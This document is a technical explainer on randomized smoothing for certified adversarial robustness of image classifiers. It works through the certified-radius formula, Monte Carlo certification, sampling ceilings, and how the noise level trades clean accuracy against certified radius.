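# Choosing the noise level in randomized smoothing: clean accuracy against certified radius

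## How randomized smoothing works and where the noise level enters

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably stable against small changes to its input. It runs an existing classifier, usually a neural network, on many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise added, and returns the class that comes out most often. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the answer. The method's main setting is the standard deviation of the noise, σ. More noise can extend the guarantee to larger changes, but it also obscures more of the input, so the classifier usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

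Adversarial perturbations are changes an attacker makes to an input so that a classifier fails, and they are often too small for a person to notice. The work on Gaussian smoothing measures their size by the ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 1.0 could change one pixel by its full range of 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by about 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by about 8. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) notes that the accuracy of modern classifiers often drops to nearly zero when the attacker can use perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to 0.5. Many earlier defences worked only until somebody built a stronger attack, but a certified defence covers every perturbation within the stated radius, including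 those that nobody has tried.

### The guarantee

Call the ordinary classifier the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f is most likely to return on a noisy copy of the input x:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

N(0, σ²I) is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. σ is the smoothing noise level, and the basic method uses the same σ for all inputs. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) first certified classifiers this way in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, with a looser bound than the one generally used today. The current bound comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

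Let p_A be the vote share of the winning class, meaning the probability that f returns it on a noisy copy of x, and let p_B be the same probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every perturbed input x + δ whose perturbation δ has an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

This R is the certified radius. The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a number of standard deviations. A share of 0.5 gives 0, 0.84 gives about 1, 0.977 about 2 and 0.9987 about 3. Φ⁻¹ therefore converts the size of a majority into a distance in units of σ, and multiplying by σ gives the distance between images.

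In practice almost everyone uses a shorter form. The runner-up can never have more than 1 − p_A of the votes, and putting that worst case into the formula gives

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

The short form gives only a slightly smaller radius than the two-probability form when most of the votes for other classes go to the runner-up, which Cohen and colleagues found to be typical. The difference grows when those votes are spread over several classes. If the winner has 45 percent and the runner-up 20 percent, the short form certifies nothing, because p_A is below one half, while the two-probability form still gives a radius of about 0.36σ. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this difference matters most at large σ, where the votes spread over more classes.

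The proof is short when there are only two classes. For a fixed perturbation δ, the noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud around x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. We know only that the region where f returns class A holds a share p_A of the first cloud. We then need to find the smallest share of the second cloud that this region could hold.

To find the worst case, compare the two clouds point by point. At a point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original one is exp(aδᵀz + b), where a = 1/σ² and b does not depend on z. The ratio therefore grows steadily in the direction of δ. The worst region for the defender collects its share p_A of the first cloud from the points where this ratio is lowest, which are the points furthest back against the direction of δ. Those points make up a half-space, everything on one side of a flat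 boundary at right angles to δ. (The argument is essentially the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing.) For the half-space to hold a share p_A of the first cloud, its boundary has to lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) in front of x. Moving the input by δ brings it closer to the boundary by the length of δ, which is ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations, so class A keeps at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the votes. That is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more than two classes, the proof adds a second half-space for the runner-up on the far side. The winner's share falls and the runner-up's share rises as δ grows, the two meet halfway, and this is where the factor ½ in the longer formula comes from.

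The argument does not depend on how f works inside, so it applies to a network of any size. The radius R cannot be increased without knowing more about f, because for any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same vote shares at x whose smoothed prediction changes. Real networks are rarely that worst case. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the robust radius, which is the distance to the nearest input that gets a different label, from the certified radius, which is a lower bound on it, so a small certified radius does not prove that an attack exists.

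The noise level multiplies the rest of the formula, and it also affects p_A, because the share of noisy copies that f labels correctly depends on how noisy they are.

### Certifying one input

For a neural network nobody can compute p_A exactly, so it has to come from sampling. Cohen and colleagues do this with a procedure they call CERTIFY:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of x, run f on each, and take the most frequent class as the guess for the winner.
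2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many of them f assigns to that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, a number that lies above the true p_A with probability at most α = 0.001. The method is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which works from the exact binomial distribution.
4. If the bound is at or below one half, abstain. Otherwise return the class together with R = σΦ⁻¹(lower bound).

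The first batch is separate because using the same counts to pick the class and to estimate its share would bias the estimate upward. A poor guess in the first step doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the class will most likely fail to reach one half in the second batch, and the procedure will then abstain.

Suppose the input is a photograph of a cat and σ is 0.5. f labels 91 of the first 100 copies as "cat". It labels 90,000 of the next 100,000 as "cat", so the observed share is 0.900 and the lower bound is about 0.897. Since Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.265, or roughly 0.63. The formula from the proof also gives the worst case at shorter distances. After a perturbation of length 0.3, "cat" still has at least Φ(1.265 − 0.6), or about 75 percent, of the votes. If the second batch had been only 1,000 copies, with 900 votes for "cat", the bound would have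 dropped to about 0.867 and the radius to 0.56. If "cat" had won only 50,300 of the 100,000 votes, the bound would have been about 0.498 and CERTIFY would have abstained, even though "cat" had a majority in the sample.

Sampling also limits the best possible outcome, since even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies only about 3.8σ.

With α at 0.001, the chance that CERTIFY returns a radius within which g is not constant is at most 0.1 percent for each input. This guarantee holds only if CERTIFY counts the vote of every noisy copy. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) gives the example of a system that discards nine out of ten noisy inputs. A label that wins nine tenths of the remaining votes appears to have a probability of 0.9, but the probability that a noisy copy both survives the filter and gets that label may be only 0.09. Putting 0.9 into the ordinary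 formula then gives a radius within which the prediction can change.

The large second batch makes certification slow. On Cohen and colleagues' hardware, it took 15 seconds per image for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, and 110 seconds per image for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) still gives 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input as the typical requirement for tight bounds. Predicting a class without a radius is much faster. Cohen and colleagues do this with a second procedure, PREDICT, which returns the most frequent class, or abstains if the top two are too close for a statistical test to separate. With 100 copies at σ = 0.25, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and abstained on 12 percent of images. With 10,000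 copies, it abstained on 1 percent.

### Training noise and smoothing noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it yields a useful radius only if f labels noisy copies correctly most of the time. A network trained only on clean images generally does not, because the noisy copies are so unlike its training images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and adding independent noise of standard deviation 0.25 to each one moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 0.25 × √3072, or 14. Almost no noisy copy lands near the original, and as a group the noisy copies hardly overlap with natural images. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean images, and its accuracy fell to between 9 and 16 percent, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

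(A distance of 14 may look odd next to certified radii below 1. But the noise spreads over thousands of directions, and along the one direction of a given perturbation its standard deviation is only σ. That direction is the only one that matters in the proof.)

The usual remedy is Gaussian training, which adds fresh noise to every training image and minimises the ordinary classification loss on the result. Cohen and colleagues justify this by starting from the ideal objective, which is to maximise the log-probability that f labels a noisy copy correctly, summed over the training images. That probability is computed by counting correct and incorrect labels, which gives no useful gradient, so they replace each count with the softmax probability of the correct label. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the negative of the standard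 cross-entropy loss on noisy images is a lower bound on the softmax version of the objective, and minimising the loss raises that bound.

The training noise is the standard deviation of the noise added to the training images, and the smoothing noise is the σ in the definition of g and in the radius formula. Cohen and colleagues set the two equal, as do many later papers, so it is easy to speak of a model's noise level as if there were only one. The theorem does not require them to be equal. The training noise affects the radius only through p_A, so a badly chosen training noise can make certificates small or cause abstentions, but it cannot make a certificate false.

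Denoised smoothing avoids retraining the classifier. Salman and colleagues put a denoiser D, a network that removes Gaussian noise from images, in front of a fixed classifier f trained on clean images. Each noisy copy goes through the denoiser and then the classifier, and the votes are counts of f(D(x + ε)). The theorem applies to the two together as one base classifier, so the certificate carries over unchanged. They trained a separate denoiser for each σ, either to reconstruct the clean image or to preserve the label that the classifier gives it. Carlini and colleagues replaced these denoisers with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise of many strengths. The model's input is an image multiplied by √a plus noise of variance 1 − a, where a depends on the step of the noising process. Dividing this input by √a gives the original image plus smoothing noise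 with σ² = (1 − a)/a. A single model therefore works for every σ: they find the step with the right a, multiply the noisy copy by √a, denoise it once and classify the result. They used one denoising pass because ordinary classifiers were more accurate on its output than on that of the full multi-step process. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) likewise finds that errors accumulate over many steps and leave the denoised image substantially different from the clean one.

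### Clean accuracy, certified accuracy and average certified radius

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. An abstention counts as an error. Clean accuracy is the value at r = 0, which is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unperturbed inputs. This differs from the base classifier's accuracy on clean images, which can be much higher. Plotting certified accuracy against r for one fixed classifier gives its certified accuracy curve, which never rises as r grows. These figures are approximate because each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for this and find that it makes a negligible difference at small α.

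Many papers condense the curve into one number, the average certified radius (ACR). *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the mean certified radius over the test set, counting the radius as 0 for every input the smoothed classifier gets wrong. Zhai and colleagues used ACR to compare training methods.

For example, a test set might have five images. CERTIFY labels three correctly, with certified radii of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3, labels one incorrectly, and abstains on the last. Clean accuracy is 60 percent, and certified accuracy is 40 percent at radius 0.5 and 20 percent at radius 1.0. The ACR is (1.2 + 0.6 + 0.3)/5 = 0.42. It is also the area under the certified accuracy curve. The curve is at 60 percent up to radius 0.3, 40 percent from there to 0.6, and 20 percent from there to 1.2, so the area is 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.12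 = 0.42.

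## What the radius formula implies about a larger noise level

In the short formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), raising the noise level σ usually lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A). Doubling σ doubles the radius only if the vote share p_A stays the same. Much about the tradeoff can be worked out from this formula by arithmetic, without training a network.

### The break-even vote share

Suppose an input has vote share p₁ at noise level σ₁ and vote share p₂ at a larger noise level σ₂. The larger level gives the larger radius when σ₂Φ⁻¹(p₂) is more than σ₁Φ⁻¹(p₁), or

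Φ⁻¹(p₂) > (σ₁/σ₂) Φ⁻¹(p₁)

If σ doubles, Φ⁻¹(p) can fall by half without reducing the radius. For example, an input with a vote share of 0.99 at σ = 0.25 has a Φ⁻¹(p) of 2.33 and a radius of 0.58. At σ = 0.5, the same radius needs a Φ⁻¹(p) of only 1.16, which corresponds to a vote share of about 0.88. At σ = 1.0, it needs a Φ⁻¹(p) of 0.58, or a vote share of about 0.72.

How much an input can afford to lose depends on where it starts:

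| Vote share at σ = 0.25 | Radius | Break-even share at σ = 0.5 | Break-even share at σ = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

When σ doubles, an input whose top class starts with 99.9 percent of the votes can keep the same certified radius while the share for other classes rises from 0.1 percent to 6.1 percent. If the top class starts with 60 percent, the share for other classes can only rise from 40 percent to 45. The top class always needs at least half of the votes to keep the same radius, however large σ₂ is.

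The condition does not depend on why the vote share changed. It uses the resulting share, p₂, whether one keeps the same network and adds more noise at prediction time or trains a new network for the higher noise level.

For small changes in σ, Kung and Chen (2023), in *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing using Quasiconcave Optimization*, differentiate the formula:

dR/dσ = Φ⁻¹(p_A) + σ · dΦ⁻¹(p_A)/dσ

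The derivative of the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) with respect to σ is Φ⁻¹(p_A) + σ · dΦ⁻¹(p_A)/dσ. The first term is the gain from the larger multiplier, and the second, normally negative, is the loss from the lower vote share. The radius grows as long as a 1 percent increase in σ lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by less than 1 percent.

Certifying a radius r requires a vote share of at least Φ(r/σ). For r = 0.5, that is 0.977 at σ = 0.25, 0.841 at σ = 0.5 and 0.691 at σ = 1.0. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs for which the base classifier gives the correct label at least that often under noise. More noise lowers the required share at every positive radius, but at r = 0 the requirement is a bare majority for any σ. If more noise also makes the base classifier give the correct label less often, the lower requirement can offset that loss at positive radii but not in clean accuracy.

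The comparison so far uses the short formula, and the two-probability formula can reverse it. Suppose an input has a vote share of 0.70 at σ = 0.25, for a radius of 0.13 under the short formula, and at σ = 1.0 its votes split as in the earlier example, with 45 percent for the winner and 20 percent for the runner-up. The short formula gives a larger radius at σ = 0.25, but the two-probability formula gives a much larger radius at σ = 1.0. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* points out that the two-probability formula needs confidence bounds on both probabilities, and that these must hold simultaneously at the stated risk α.

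### The radius ceiling

So far p_A has been the true vote share. CERTIFY instead uses a lower confidence bound on that share, which stays below 1 even if every sampled copy gets the same label.

If the true share is p, the chance that all n copies vote for the same class is pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson bound after a unanimous vote is the value of p at which this chance equals α, because with any smaller p the unanimous vote would have been less likely than α. Solving pⁿ = α gives p = α^(1/n), and the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

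R_max = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

Cohen and colleagues derive this by imagining a base classifier that returns the same class everywhere. Its smoothed version is stable at any distance, and CERTIFY still reports a finite radius. With α = 0.001 the ceiling is:

| Samples n | Bound after a unanimous vote | Ceiling | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
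| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

(Some papers round the ceiling to 4σ, as Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, do. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes.)

The gap between the bound and 1 is roughly ln(1/α)/n, or 6.9/n for α = 0.001, so ten times as many samples make it ten times smaller. But the tail of a bell curve shrinks roughly like exp(−z²/2), where z is the number of standard deviations, so a tail ten times smaller begins only a little further out. The ceiling rises by 0.61σ between 10,000 and 100,000 samples and by 0.54σ between 100,000 and 1,000,000. Accepting more risk does not help much either. With 100,000 samples, raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 moves the ceiling from 3.81σ to 3.91σ.

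Doubling σ, by contrast, doubles the ceiling without extra computation. Suppose the goal is a radius of 2.0 for an input on which every noisy copy gets the same label. At σ = 1.0, this radius is two standard deviations, and about 300 samples are enough. At σ = 0.5, it is four standard deviations and requires the 218,000 samples mentioned above. At σ = 0.25, it is eight and requires about 10¹⁶ samples, which would take roughly 390,000 years for one image at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet.

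Even a modest increase in n adds a lot of computation across a whole test set. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 samples each, at over 1,500 GPU hours. A million samples per image would take over 15,000 hours and raise the ceiling on the certified radius by 14 percent. Better statistical methods can save some of this computation. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) replaces the fixed sample size with procedures that aim to decide whether an input is robust at a given radius from as few samples as possible. He also gives a randomized version of the Clopper–Pearson interval with strictly stronger certificates. But under any valid method, n unanimous votes are compatible with a true share slightly below 1, so the ceiling still grows slowly with n.

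The ceiling is visible in published results. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 25 percent at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1.0, just past its ceiling of 0.95. With σ = 0.12 the ceiling is 0.46, and certified accuracy falls from 60 percent at radius 0.25 to zero at 0.5. Accuracy drops this sharply because many inputs have nearly unanimous votes, so their radii cluster at or just below the ceiling. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) call these drops "certified accuracy waterfalls" and note that the problem is worst at small σ. The ceiling also helps catch errors in tables. Cohen and colleagues' summary for ImageNet lists σ = 0.50 as the best choice at radius 2.0, with 19 percent certified accuracy. That cannot be right, since the ceiling for σ = 0.50 is 1.91, and their detailed results give the 19 percent to σ = 1.00.

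A large target radius therefore requires a large σ, even for inputs that the model would classify better with a smaller σ. This is one reason to vary σ between inputs, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) claims strong results at both small and large radii that a fixed noise variance cannot match.

### A flat boundary: the linear classifier

The simplest case in which p_A has an exact formula is a linear classifier with two classes. It divides the input space along a flat boundary, where wᵀx + b = 0, and labels each input by the side it is on. Let m be the distance from an input to the boundary. Only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary can carry a copy across, and that part is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A copy stays on its side if the noise moves it less than m towards the boundary, so

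p_A = Φ(m/σ), and R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(m/σ)) = m

For a two-class linear classifier with exact probabilities, the noise level σ cancels out of the certified radius, which equals the input's distance from the decision boundary. For an input at distance 0.5, the vote share falls from 0.977 at σ = 0.25 to 0.841 at σ = 0.5 and 0.691 at σ = 1.0, but the radius stays at 0.5. Cohen and colleagues prove this result and also prove that the smoothed classifier is identical to the linear one, because more than half of the noise cloud always lies on the side that contains its centre. Clean accuracy therefore doesn't change with σ either, so there is no tradeoff between accuracy and radius.

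The vote share can therefore fall without weakening the guarantee. Some fall is expected, because wider noise puts more samples across a boundary at a fixed distance. The break-even shares in the first table are those a flat boundary would produce, so the certified radius grows if the vote share falls more slowly than it would next to a flat boundary and shrinks if it falls faster.

With finite sampling, the certified radius depends on σ even for a linear classifier. For an input at distance 1 from the boundary, the correct radius is 1.00 at every σ. With 100,000 samples, α = 0.001 and a typical vote count, CERTIFY returns about 0.38 at σ = 0.1, 0.91 at σ = 0.25, 0.99 at σ = 0.5 and 0.95 at σ = 4. At σ = 0.1 the vote is unanimous, so 0.38 is the largest radius that CERTIFY can return at that σ with 100,000 samples. Súkeník and colleagues plot the same effect, with the certified radius falling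 towards zero as σ gets very small.

The smaller loss at σ = 4 has a different cause. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) approximates the observed vote share as normally distributed around p_A with variance p_A(1 − p_A)/n. When p_A is near one half and n is 100,000, the lower bound lies about 0.005 below the observed share. This lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by about 0.012, and the formula then multiplies the error by σ. At σ = 4 the loss is about 0.05. With 1,000 samples it would be roughly ten times as large. (The approximation is no use for the ceiling itself, because a unanimous vote has an estimated variance of zero.)

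### Curved boundaries: the interval example

A boundary that curves around the input gives a different result. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that enough noise makes a bounded region, meaning one of limited extent, shrink and eventually vanish. A one-dimensional example is enough to show what happens to the certified radius.

Let class A occupy the interval from −1 to 1, let the other class occupy everything outside it, and put the input at the midpoint. Noise can now carry a copy out on either side, so

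p_A = 2Φ(1/σ) − 1

This is always lower than the Φ(1/σ) of a flat boundary at the same distance, and the gap widens as σ grows. The table compares the two shapes. The sampled columns again assume 100,000 samples, α = 0.001 and a typical count.

| σ | Flat boundary, exact | Flat boundary, sampled | Interval, exact | Interval, sampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
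| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | none | none |

At the midpoint of the interval, the vote share for the interval's class is 0.954 with σ = 0.5 and 0.683 with σ = 1.0. It drops below one half just above σ = 1.48, and the smoothed classifier then assigns even the midpoint to the other class.

The sampled radius for the interval rises to a peak of about 0.91 near σ = 0.3, then falls to zero. With exact probabilities, the radius would only fall as σ grows, because at small σ the vote share is so close to 1 that Φ⁻¹(p_A) is already very large. The same is true at the centre of a ball in any number of dimensions, which follows from Ehrhard's inequality, a theorem about the Gaussian probability of convex sets. The rise must therefore come from a limit on how close to 1 a vote share can get in practice,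 and with sampling that limit sets the radius ceiling. Mohapatra and colleagues describe the same rise and fall at the centre of a ball-shaped region, with a lower peak in higher dimensions. They attribute the fall to the vanishing region and the rise to the factor σ in the radius formula, but that factor produces a rise only when the vote share is limited in this way. For an input at the centre of a bounded convex region, a larger σ helps only by lifting the ceiling.

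Real networks mostly show the same rise and fall. For two CIFAR-10 models and two ImageNet models, Kung and Chen searched a grid for the best σ for each input, then checked the slope of the radius curve at 20 other values of σ. They kept the classifiers fixed while varying σ. Depending on the model, the curve had a single peak for between 90 and 98 percent of inputs, at a σ that differed from input to input. The radii came from lower confidence bounds, so the ceiling also affects the rising part of these curves, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the decision regions.

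The interval example also shows that a falling certified radius can exaggerate the loss of actual stability. At σ = 1.0 the certified radius is 0.48, but the smoothed classifier keeps returning class A until the input is about 0.93 from the midpoint. The radius formula covers the worst case, in which the 31.7 percent of votes for the other class all lie on one side of the input. In the interval example those votes are split evenly between two sides, so moving towards one side means moving away from the other. Cohen and colleagues construct a more extreme case in which the other class holds only an interval centred on the input, containing slightly less than half of the noise cloud. The smoothed classifier then returns the same class everywhere, yet the certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero.

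Reversing the interval gives an example where more noise increases even the exact radius. Suppose the input is at 0 and the other class occupies only the interval from 1 to 2, with class A everywhere else. At σ = 0.5, the vote share for class A is 0.977 and the radius is 1.00, almost the same as for a flat boundary. At σ = 1.0, some copies land past 2, back in class A. The share is 0.864, above the break-even share of 0.841, so the radius grows to 1.10. At σ = 2.0, the share is 0.850 and the radius is 2.07.

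But once σ passes 0.74, the other class no longer has a majority even at the centre of its interval. The smoothed classifier then returns class A everywhere, so if the original labels between 1 and 2 were correct, it misclassifies every input there.

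## Why more noise costs accuracy: proofs about decision regions and data

In the reversed interval, the base classifier is correct everywhere, and smoothing alone causes the errors by moving the decision boundary. Accuracy can also fall because noise makes inputs from different classes look alike, so even the best possible base classifier mislabels more of the noisy copies. Training on noisy data can then put the boundary where it suits noisy inputs but is wrong for clean ones.

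### Class overlap: two Gaussian classes

Suppose each input is a single number. Class A is normally distributed around 1 and class B around −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are equally common. The best boundary is at 0, with an error rate of 2.3 percent. Adding noise of standard deviation σ increases the standard deviation of both classes to √(0.25 + σ²). The best boundary is still at 0, but the error rate on noisy inputs rises to Φ(−1/√(0.25 + σ²)).

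This overlap lowers the vote shares but does not reduce the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy, because a single threshold is a linear classifier and smoothing does not change a linear classifier's predictions.

The result changes when one class is more common. If class A makes up 80 percent of the inputs and class B 20 percent, the best boundary for noisy inputs is at −½(0.25 + σ²) ln 4. Noise makes each input less informative about its class, so the best guess depends more on which class is common. The boundary therefore moves from −0.17 without noise to −0.87 at σ = 1.0, almost to the centre of class B, and smoothing does not move it back.

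| σ | Equal classes: base classifier's errors on noisy inputs | Equal classes: smoothed classifier's errors on clean inputs | 80/20 classes: smoothed classifier's errors on clean inputs | 80/20 classes: errors within class B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 3.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| 1.0 | 18.6% | 2.3% | 7.9% | 39.5% |

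So class overlap always lowers vote shares, but it reduces clean accuracy only if it also moves the decision boundary. When it does, almost all of the lost accuracy comes from the rarer class.

### Bounded regions shrink and vanish

Mohapatra and colleagues study the other source of loss. They keep the base classifier fixed and compare the region labeled as a given class before and after smoothing. With c classes, the winning class must have at least 1/c of the votes, so they count every point where the given class has at least that share as part of its smoothed region. This overestimates the region, so the real shrinkage is at least as large as the one they prove.

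Their first result covers bounded regions, which fit inside a ball of some finite radius ρ. In d dimensions, the smallest ball that contains the smoothed region is strictly smaller than the original one whenever

σ > ρ√(c / (2(d − 1)))

With two classes, a ball-shaped decision region shrinks at any σ. The ball lies entirely on one side of the tangent plane at any point on its surface, so noise centred on that point lands outside the ball more than half the time.

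With enough noise the region disappears. In a ball-shaped region the centre has the highest vote share, which is the probability that the noise vector is shorter than ρ. In high dimensions almost every noise vector has a length close to σ√d, so this probability drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as σ passes ρ/√d. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the region has gone by σ = ρ√(c/d). (Their summary table calls this a lower bound on the vanishing level, but the proof makes it an upper bound. For two classes and ρ = 1, they compute vanishing levels of 0.651 in 3 dimensions and 0.141 in 50, and the formula gives 0.816 and 0.2.)

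They then apply the result to images. All images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a ball of radius √d/2 around the uniform mid-grey image. If a class's region fits inside this ball, the two-class formula implies that no input of the class can have a certified radius when σ ≥ 0.708, whatever the dimension d. The exact limit for CIFAR-10 is lower, about 0.50.

Yet Cohen and colleagues certify 12 percent of ImageNet images at radius 3.0 with σ = 1.0. The regions of those images' classes must therefore extend well outside the ball of valid images. Training with Gaussian noise plausibly explains this, because the noisy copies mostly fall outside the range of valid pixel values and the network learns to label them too. The vanishing theorem is correct, but its assumption about where a class's region lies fails for at least some classes of the networks people smooth in practice.

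### Cones and other unbounded regions

A semi-bounded region extends without limit but lies entirely on one side of some flat boundary, as a cone does. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if such a region fits inside a narrow enough cone, it recedes once σ is large enough. With two classes, any cone narrower than a half-space is narrow enough. With more classes, the angle between the cone's axis and its side must be below a limit that depends on c and d. They put the limit at 76.7 degrees for MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), 83.2 for CIFAR-10 and 75.2 for ImageNet.

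If the region is a cone, its tip recedes by a distance exactly proportional to σ, and the region never vanishes, however large σ is, because scaling a cone about its tip leaves it unchanged.

The tip can recede a long way in high dimensions. At distance t from the tip, a cone with half-angle θ has a radius of t tan θ, and noise moves a copy of the input sideways by about σ√(d − 1). With two classes, the smoothed boundary crosses the axis roughly where these two lengths are equal, so the tip recedes by about σ√(d − 1)/tan θ. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, this is about 55σ at a half-angle of 45 degrees. At 89 degrees, when the cone is almost flat, the tip still recedes by about one σ.

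The theorems do not cover regions that no half-space contains, such as everything outside a ball. With two classes, that outer region grows as the ball shrinks. The theorems also do not prove that accuracy falls, which depends on whether any test inputs lie where the predicted class changes.

Another flaw in the definition of shrinkage is that a region can shrink in this sense without ending up inside the original one, as Pal and Sulam (2023) point out in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*. For example, a class might occupy the interval from −1 to 1 except for a narrow gap between −0.1 and 0.1. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 pulls the outer edges inward, so the region counts as smaller, but it also fills the gap.

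### A compact class that grows under noise training

So far the base classifier has stayed fixed while σ changed. Mohapatra and colleagues also analyse a case in which the classifier is trained on noisy data, and there the decision region of a compact class grows. Inputs are again single numbers. One class makes up half of the data and is concentrated around 0. The other has a main group around −a and a small group far away on the other side of 0, at ka, which contains a share ε of all the data. They smooth the best classifier for the noisy data.

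They prove that if k > 1/(2ε) − 1, the compact class's region grows in proportion to σ² at large σ. The condition means the far group is distant enough that the average of its class is on the same side of 0 as the far group.

Suppose 50 percent of the data lie at 0, 45 percent at −1 and 5 percent at 20, ignoring the spread within each group. At σ = 2, the smoothed classifier labels all three groups correctly. Just above σ = 2.18, it assigns the whole group at −1 to the compact class, and clean accuracy drops from 100 percent to 55 percent. This σ is more than twice the distance between the two main groups, but the data span 21 units, so rescaling them to a range of 1 moves the switch to σ ≈ 0.10.

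The cause is the same as in the 80/20 example. The two classes are equally common overall, but the far group is too distant to affect the classification near −1. That leaves 50 parts of one class against 45 of the other, and with enough noise this small imbalance determines the noise-trained classifier's label there.

The example is one-dimensional and assumes that training finds the best possible classifier. For real data, Mohapatra and colleagues argue that noise training enlarges compact classes, which offsets some of the shrinkage from smoothing, but that at high σ it can enlarge them too much. Their per-class accuracies on CIFAR-10 grow further apart as σ rises, but this would happen under either mechanism.

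### Interference distance: when noise training helps

Pal and Sulam ask directly whether noise in training makes the smoothed classifier more accurate on clean inputs. They study two classes on a bounded domain, assume that training finds the best classifier for whatever data it receives, and let the training noise differ from the smoothing noise. The answer depends on what they call the interference distance, which is the distance between separate regions of the same class. (They use the smallest such distance in one theorem and the largest in another.)

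When the regions are far apart, the smoothed classifier is more accurate if its base classifier is trained on clean data than on noisy data. Their theorem proves this for a class made up of separate balls, with noise drawn uniformly from a ball whose radius is smaller than the gaps between the class's balls. Training on noisy data shrinks each of the class's balls, and smoothing then shrinks it again.

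When the regions are close together, training with noise can help by joining them. Pal and Sulam show this with two intervals separated by a narrow gap. In a version with round numbers, class A occupies the intervals from −1 to −0.2 and from 0.2 to 1, class B occupies everything else, and the data are spread evenly from −1 to 1. The smoothing noise is uniform from −1.8 to 1.8.

1. With a base classifier trained on clean data, at most 1.6/3.6, or 44 percent, of the noisy copies get label A at any data point. The smoothed classifier returns B everywhere and is wrong on 80 percent of the data.
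2. Training with uniform noise that reaches 0.5 to either side fills the gap, because most noisy inputs found there come from class A.
3. The base classifier now returns A from −1 to 1, so the vote share for A rises to about 2/3.6, or 56 percent, across most of that range. It stays above one half up to the ends of the data. The smoothed classifier returns A for all the data and is wrong only in the gap, on 20 percent of them.

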